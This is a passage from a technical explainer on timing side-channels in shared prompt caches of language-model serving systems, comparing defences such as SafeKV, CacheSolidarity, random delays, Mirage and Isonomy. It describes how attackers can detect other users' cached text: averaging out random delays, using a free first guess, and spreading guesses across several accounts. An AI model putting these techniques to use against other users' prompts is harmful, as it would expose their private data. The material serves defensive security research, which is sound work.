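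CacheSolidarity can also switch off its restrictions when cache hits and misses take similar times, as they often do on a busy server. Switching them off could be a mistake on a server with a single queue, where other requests can still reveal a hit.

### Why shared text stays detectable

SafeKV and CacheSolidarity make it harder to reconstruct a private prompt, but they don't prevent someone from checking whether a known text is in the cache. Such a check needs only one request and can do harm even when the text is public.

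Sun and Xiao tested CacheSolidarity with its restrictions permanently switched on. They detected the first cache hit between users with an advantage of about 0.98. The flags created another leak, because an earlier user's request affected how much cached text a later request could reuse. They detected this leak with an advantage of 0.97 to 0.98.

Other selective schemes have the same limitation. Some share only fixed instructions and retrieved documents, or only prefixes above a minimum length, but anyone can still detect the text that is shared. A method borrowed from cloud storage shares a text only after the number of accounts that have sent it reaches a secret, random threshold. An attacker still has an advantage of about one divided by the number of possible thresholds, and more if the attacker controls several accounts.

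Pennas and colleagues acknowledge that neither SafeKV nor CacheSolidarity gives complete protection, and recommend separate caches where customers need it.

### Random delays

Another way to protect a shared cache is to let every request use it but hide the time saved. Adding a small random delay to each answer looks like a cheap way to do this. The difficulty is that an observer can average the delays away. If each delay varies with a standard deviation of σ, the average of k responses varies by only

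σ / √k

If response times have a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds, the average of 16 responses has a standard deviation of 5 milliseconds. That would barely hide the 68-millisecond shift that a 1,024-token cache hit caused on Sun and Xiao's test server.

*Governing the KV Cache* reported that noise of this size stopped an attack in a simulation. When Sun and Xiao added the same noise to timings recorded on an idle server, they could still detect hits on 1,024 tokens or more with an advantage of over 0.98. To reduce the advantage to 0.1, they had to add random delays averaging 0.15 to 4.9 seconds per response, which was 9 to 16 times the timing difference they were meant to hide.

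An operator could instead delay every answer so that it takes as long as a slow cache miss. Chu and colleagues point out that this removes most of the benefit users get from caching. They cite earlier work in which caching reduced the time to first token by up to 73%.

### Mirage: delaying answers after suspicious requests

*Mirage* describes a system that adds delays only when somebody appears to be guessing. The system counts how many different continuations a user tries after the same sensitive opening text, such as the start of a patient's record. Each new continuation updates a score:

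new score = 0.995ᵗ × old score + 1

Here t is the number of seconds since the last update, so the old score halves about every 138 seconds. Answers arrive at normal speed while the score is at most 1. The first continuation therefore causes no delay, but a second one soon afterwards does.

The system then holds every answer that follows the same opening until about 97% of recent cache misses would have been ready. It delays the whole stream of tokens by the same amount, so the gaps between tokens stay natural. It also randomises the order of answers that arrive together, to block attacks such as PromptPeek that use this order.

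The following times to first token come from a test with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

| System | First request for a sensitive text | Same request during an attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 149 ms | 151 ms |
| Mirage | 150 ms | 418 ms |
| Delay for every sensitive request | 417 ms | 416 ms |

Mirage cut the success rate of one published type of attack on a 14-billion-parameter model from 92.4% to 0.2%. On prompts the system treated as public, it added at most 1.5% to the typical time to first token, while separate caches added about 45%. On a busy server, its throughput was about 1.6 times that of separate caches.

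A classifier that combined 20 measurements per guess could distinguish delayed hits from real misses only slightly better than chance. *Mirage* reports a remaining advantage of about 0.06.

The free first guess is almost useless against a long password. But if a form contains one of five equally likely diseases, the first guess is right 20% of the time. One check is also enough to detect a known document. Each logged-in user has a separate score, so an attacker with several accounts could make a free guess from each.

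The system can also delay honest users. A doctor who asks two different questions about the same patient in quick succession would trigger the delays unless the operator had exempted the text.

When a request hits the cache, *Mirage* gives the processor time saved to other requests. On a small server with one queue, those requests could still reveal the hit by finishing earlier.

### Isonomy: answering when a miss would have been ready

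Sun and Xiao designed Isonomy to protect even the first request for a cached text. The server uses the cached text but holds the answer until it would have been ready if the text had not been cached. They call this hypothetical uncached request the "miss twin".

Working out the right time to release an answer is complicated because the twin might have run on another machine. Suppose machine A holds a cached text and can answer in 0.3 seconds. Without the cached text, the gateway would have sent the request to machine B, which would have taken 1.1 seconds. Isonomy can run the request on A but hold the answer until about 1.1 seconds have passed, and A can start other work after 0.3 seconds.

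Cache hits often change which machine runs a request. With eight machines, 78% of the reused tokens belonged to requests that would have run on another machine without the hit. When Sun and Xiao calculated the delay for the wrong machine, they could detect hits again.

Isonomy can find the release time in two ways. The first is to predict it from the lengths of the prompts in the queue. The predictions can't be exact, so the server adds a random margin and releases each answer at

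max(actual ready time, predicted time + margin)

It applies the same rule to requests without a hit, because otherwise the margin would reveal which requests had a hit. In a test with customers who mostly repeated their own text, this delayed answers with a hit by an average of 340 milliseconds and other answers by 19 milliseconds.

The second way is to reproduce the twin's schedule. The server reserves the places that the skipped tokens would have occupied in each step and gives them to other waiting requests that fit. If none fits, the server fills the places with dummy tokens. This method doesn't rely on predicting the release time, but it wastes more computation. In one test, 39% of the tokens the server computed were dummies.

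Both methods reduced the estimated advantage to at most 0.07, compared with up to 0.98 without protection. The results are less precise for hits of about 16,000 tokens than for hits of about 7,000. Sun and Xiao made fewer measurements at the longer length and couldn't rule out an advantage of up to roughly 0.2 there.

When customers mostly repeated their own text, two copies of the model with the prediction method kept 98.4% of the throughput of full sharing, while separating accounts kept 94.5%. When customers used more of the same documents, the prediction method kept 97.7% and separating accounts kept 80.2%. Isonomy gave stricter isolation as well as higher throughput, because it separated every request from every other, even within an account.

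The advantage over separate caches may shrink in larger systems. In the estimate for 4,096 copies, Isonomy kept about 85% of the throughput of full sharing. The method that reproduces the schedule was slower than separating accounts in both tests that compared them.

Customers get little direct benefit from these hidden hits, because their answers arrive no earlier than they would without the cached text, and their usage figures and bills also record a miss. Customers can opt a request into a sharing group, such as one conversation, to get fast answers and ordinary discounts for text cached within that group.

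A mixture-of-experts model needs extra protection because the time a step takes also depends on which experts the text uses. Without that protection, an attacker could detect cache hits with an advantage of 0.71 to 0.87 under the scheduling method. After Sun and Xiao accounted for the type of text, the advantage fell to 0.034 or less with both methods.

### The limit on hidden sharing

Isonomy gives most of the benefit of sharing to the provider. In *Where the Savings Go*, Sun and Xiao prove that any defence that hides cache hits perfectly must do the same.

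Suppose Ben's answers arrive sooner because k other accounts have sent the same document. If the defence allows an advantage of at most ε, replacing the document in one account's requests with random text of the same length can change the probability of anything Ben might observe by at most ε. Replacing it in all k accounts' requests, so that Ben no longer shares the document with anyone, can change that probability by at most k × ε.

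This limits Ben's average gain too. If his response time always lies within a range of R seconds, then

average time gained ≤ R × k × ε

In the earlier travel example, another customer's request made Ben's answer arrive 0.40 seconds sooner. If response times range from 0 to 0.5 seconds and only one other account has sent the instructions, a defence that preserves this speedup must allow an advantage of at least 0.40 / 0.5, or 0.8. A defence with no leakage would give Ben no speedup.

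The same reasoning applies to lower bills or any other benefit that Ben can observe, because he could use it to work out whether somebody else had sent the text. A provider could still pass on some of its savings by lowering prices for everyone, as long as it set those prices in advance, regardless of what was in the cache.

The proof assumes that Ben stays within the provider's rate limits and, as with separate salts, that other customers' own behaviour doesn't reveal their text. Sun and Xiao's theorems don't cover mixture-of-experts models or settle whether a provider could benefit very large customers while hiding hits from everyone else.

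A server could in principle eliminate leakage by simulating the whole queue as if customers had separate caches, then releasing every answer at the simulated time. It could save energy by skipping cached work, but it couldn't use the time saved to serve other customers sooner.

Even this saving shrinks, because the server has to add a small pause to every step that might contain a hit to allow for uncertainty about how long the skipped work would have taken. Sun and Xiao calculate that, on a busy server, these pauses could use up the time saved by one 1,024-token hit within 0.4 to 50 seconds, depending on how accurately the provider can predict how long each step takes.

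### When Isonomy is enough

Isonomy doesn't meet this strict standard, because it lets other requests use the time saved by a hit. On a small server, those requests could reveal the hit, as they could with Mirage.

Sun and Xiao therefore recommend Isonomy only where customers can't detect one another's work from the server's load. Their tests of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google services found no sign that customers could, which supports using Isonomy on the models and routes tested. For a company with only one or two copies of a model, separate caches are safer.

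Low load visibility also helps explain how Isonomy can improve a service without contradicting the limit. In a large service, thousands of accounts may each save the provider a little work. If 1,000 accounts each have an effect of 0.001 on what Ben can observe, k × ε is 1, so the formula no longer restricts his gain. Ben might notice that the service is faster overall but be unable to tell whether any particular customer had sent a text.

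### Choosing a defence

By default, private prompts should be cached separately for each group of people who trust one another. Sun and Xiao think providers that share text between these groups should make sharing an explicit option and state how much it can reveal. SafeKV, CacheSolidarity and Mirage are more useful against an attacker who needs many guesses than against one checking for a known document.

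These defences address only shared caches. Operators still need a separate rounding scale for each token to protect requests in the same batch, padding to disguise network traffic, and checksums or similar checks to catch memory faults.

| Defence | Observer it stops | Cost | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separation: salts or partitions | A customer outside the boundary who looks for cached text | 5.5% to 20% of prefill throughput when separating accounts in one study; usually more for narrower boundaries | Leaks between people who share a salt or an account |
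| Selective sharing: SafeKV | A customer looking for text that the detector recognises as private | 12% to 34% longer time to first token than full sharing in tests with two large models | Detector mistakes and any text it considers safe |
| Selective sharing: CacheSolidarity | A customer who needs several guesses | Performance 5% to 10% below full sharing on average | The first guess, the first block and the flags |
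| Hiding hits: random delays | A customer who can't average out the delays | Average delays of 0.15 to 4.9 seconds to reduce the advantage to 0.1 | Small delays leave hits easy to detect |
| Hiding hits: Mirage | A customer who makes repeated guesses from one account | Almost none at first; about 0.27 seconds per answer once triggered in one test | The first guess, attackers with several accounts and other requests in the queue |
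| Hiding hits: Isonomy, prediction method | A customer who times the request that gets the hit | About 2% of prefill throughput on two copies and 15% in an estimate for 4,096; hidden hits bring no faster answers | Other requests can reveal hits where load is visible |
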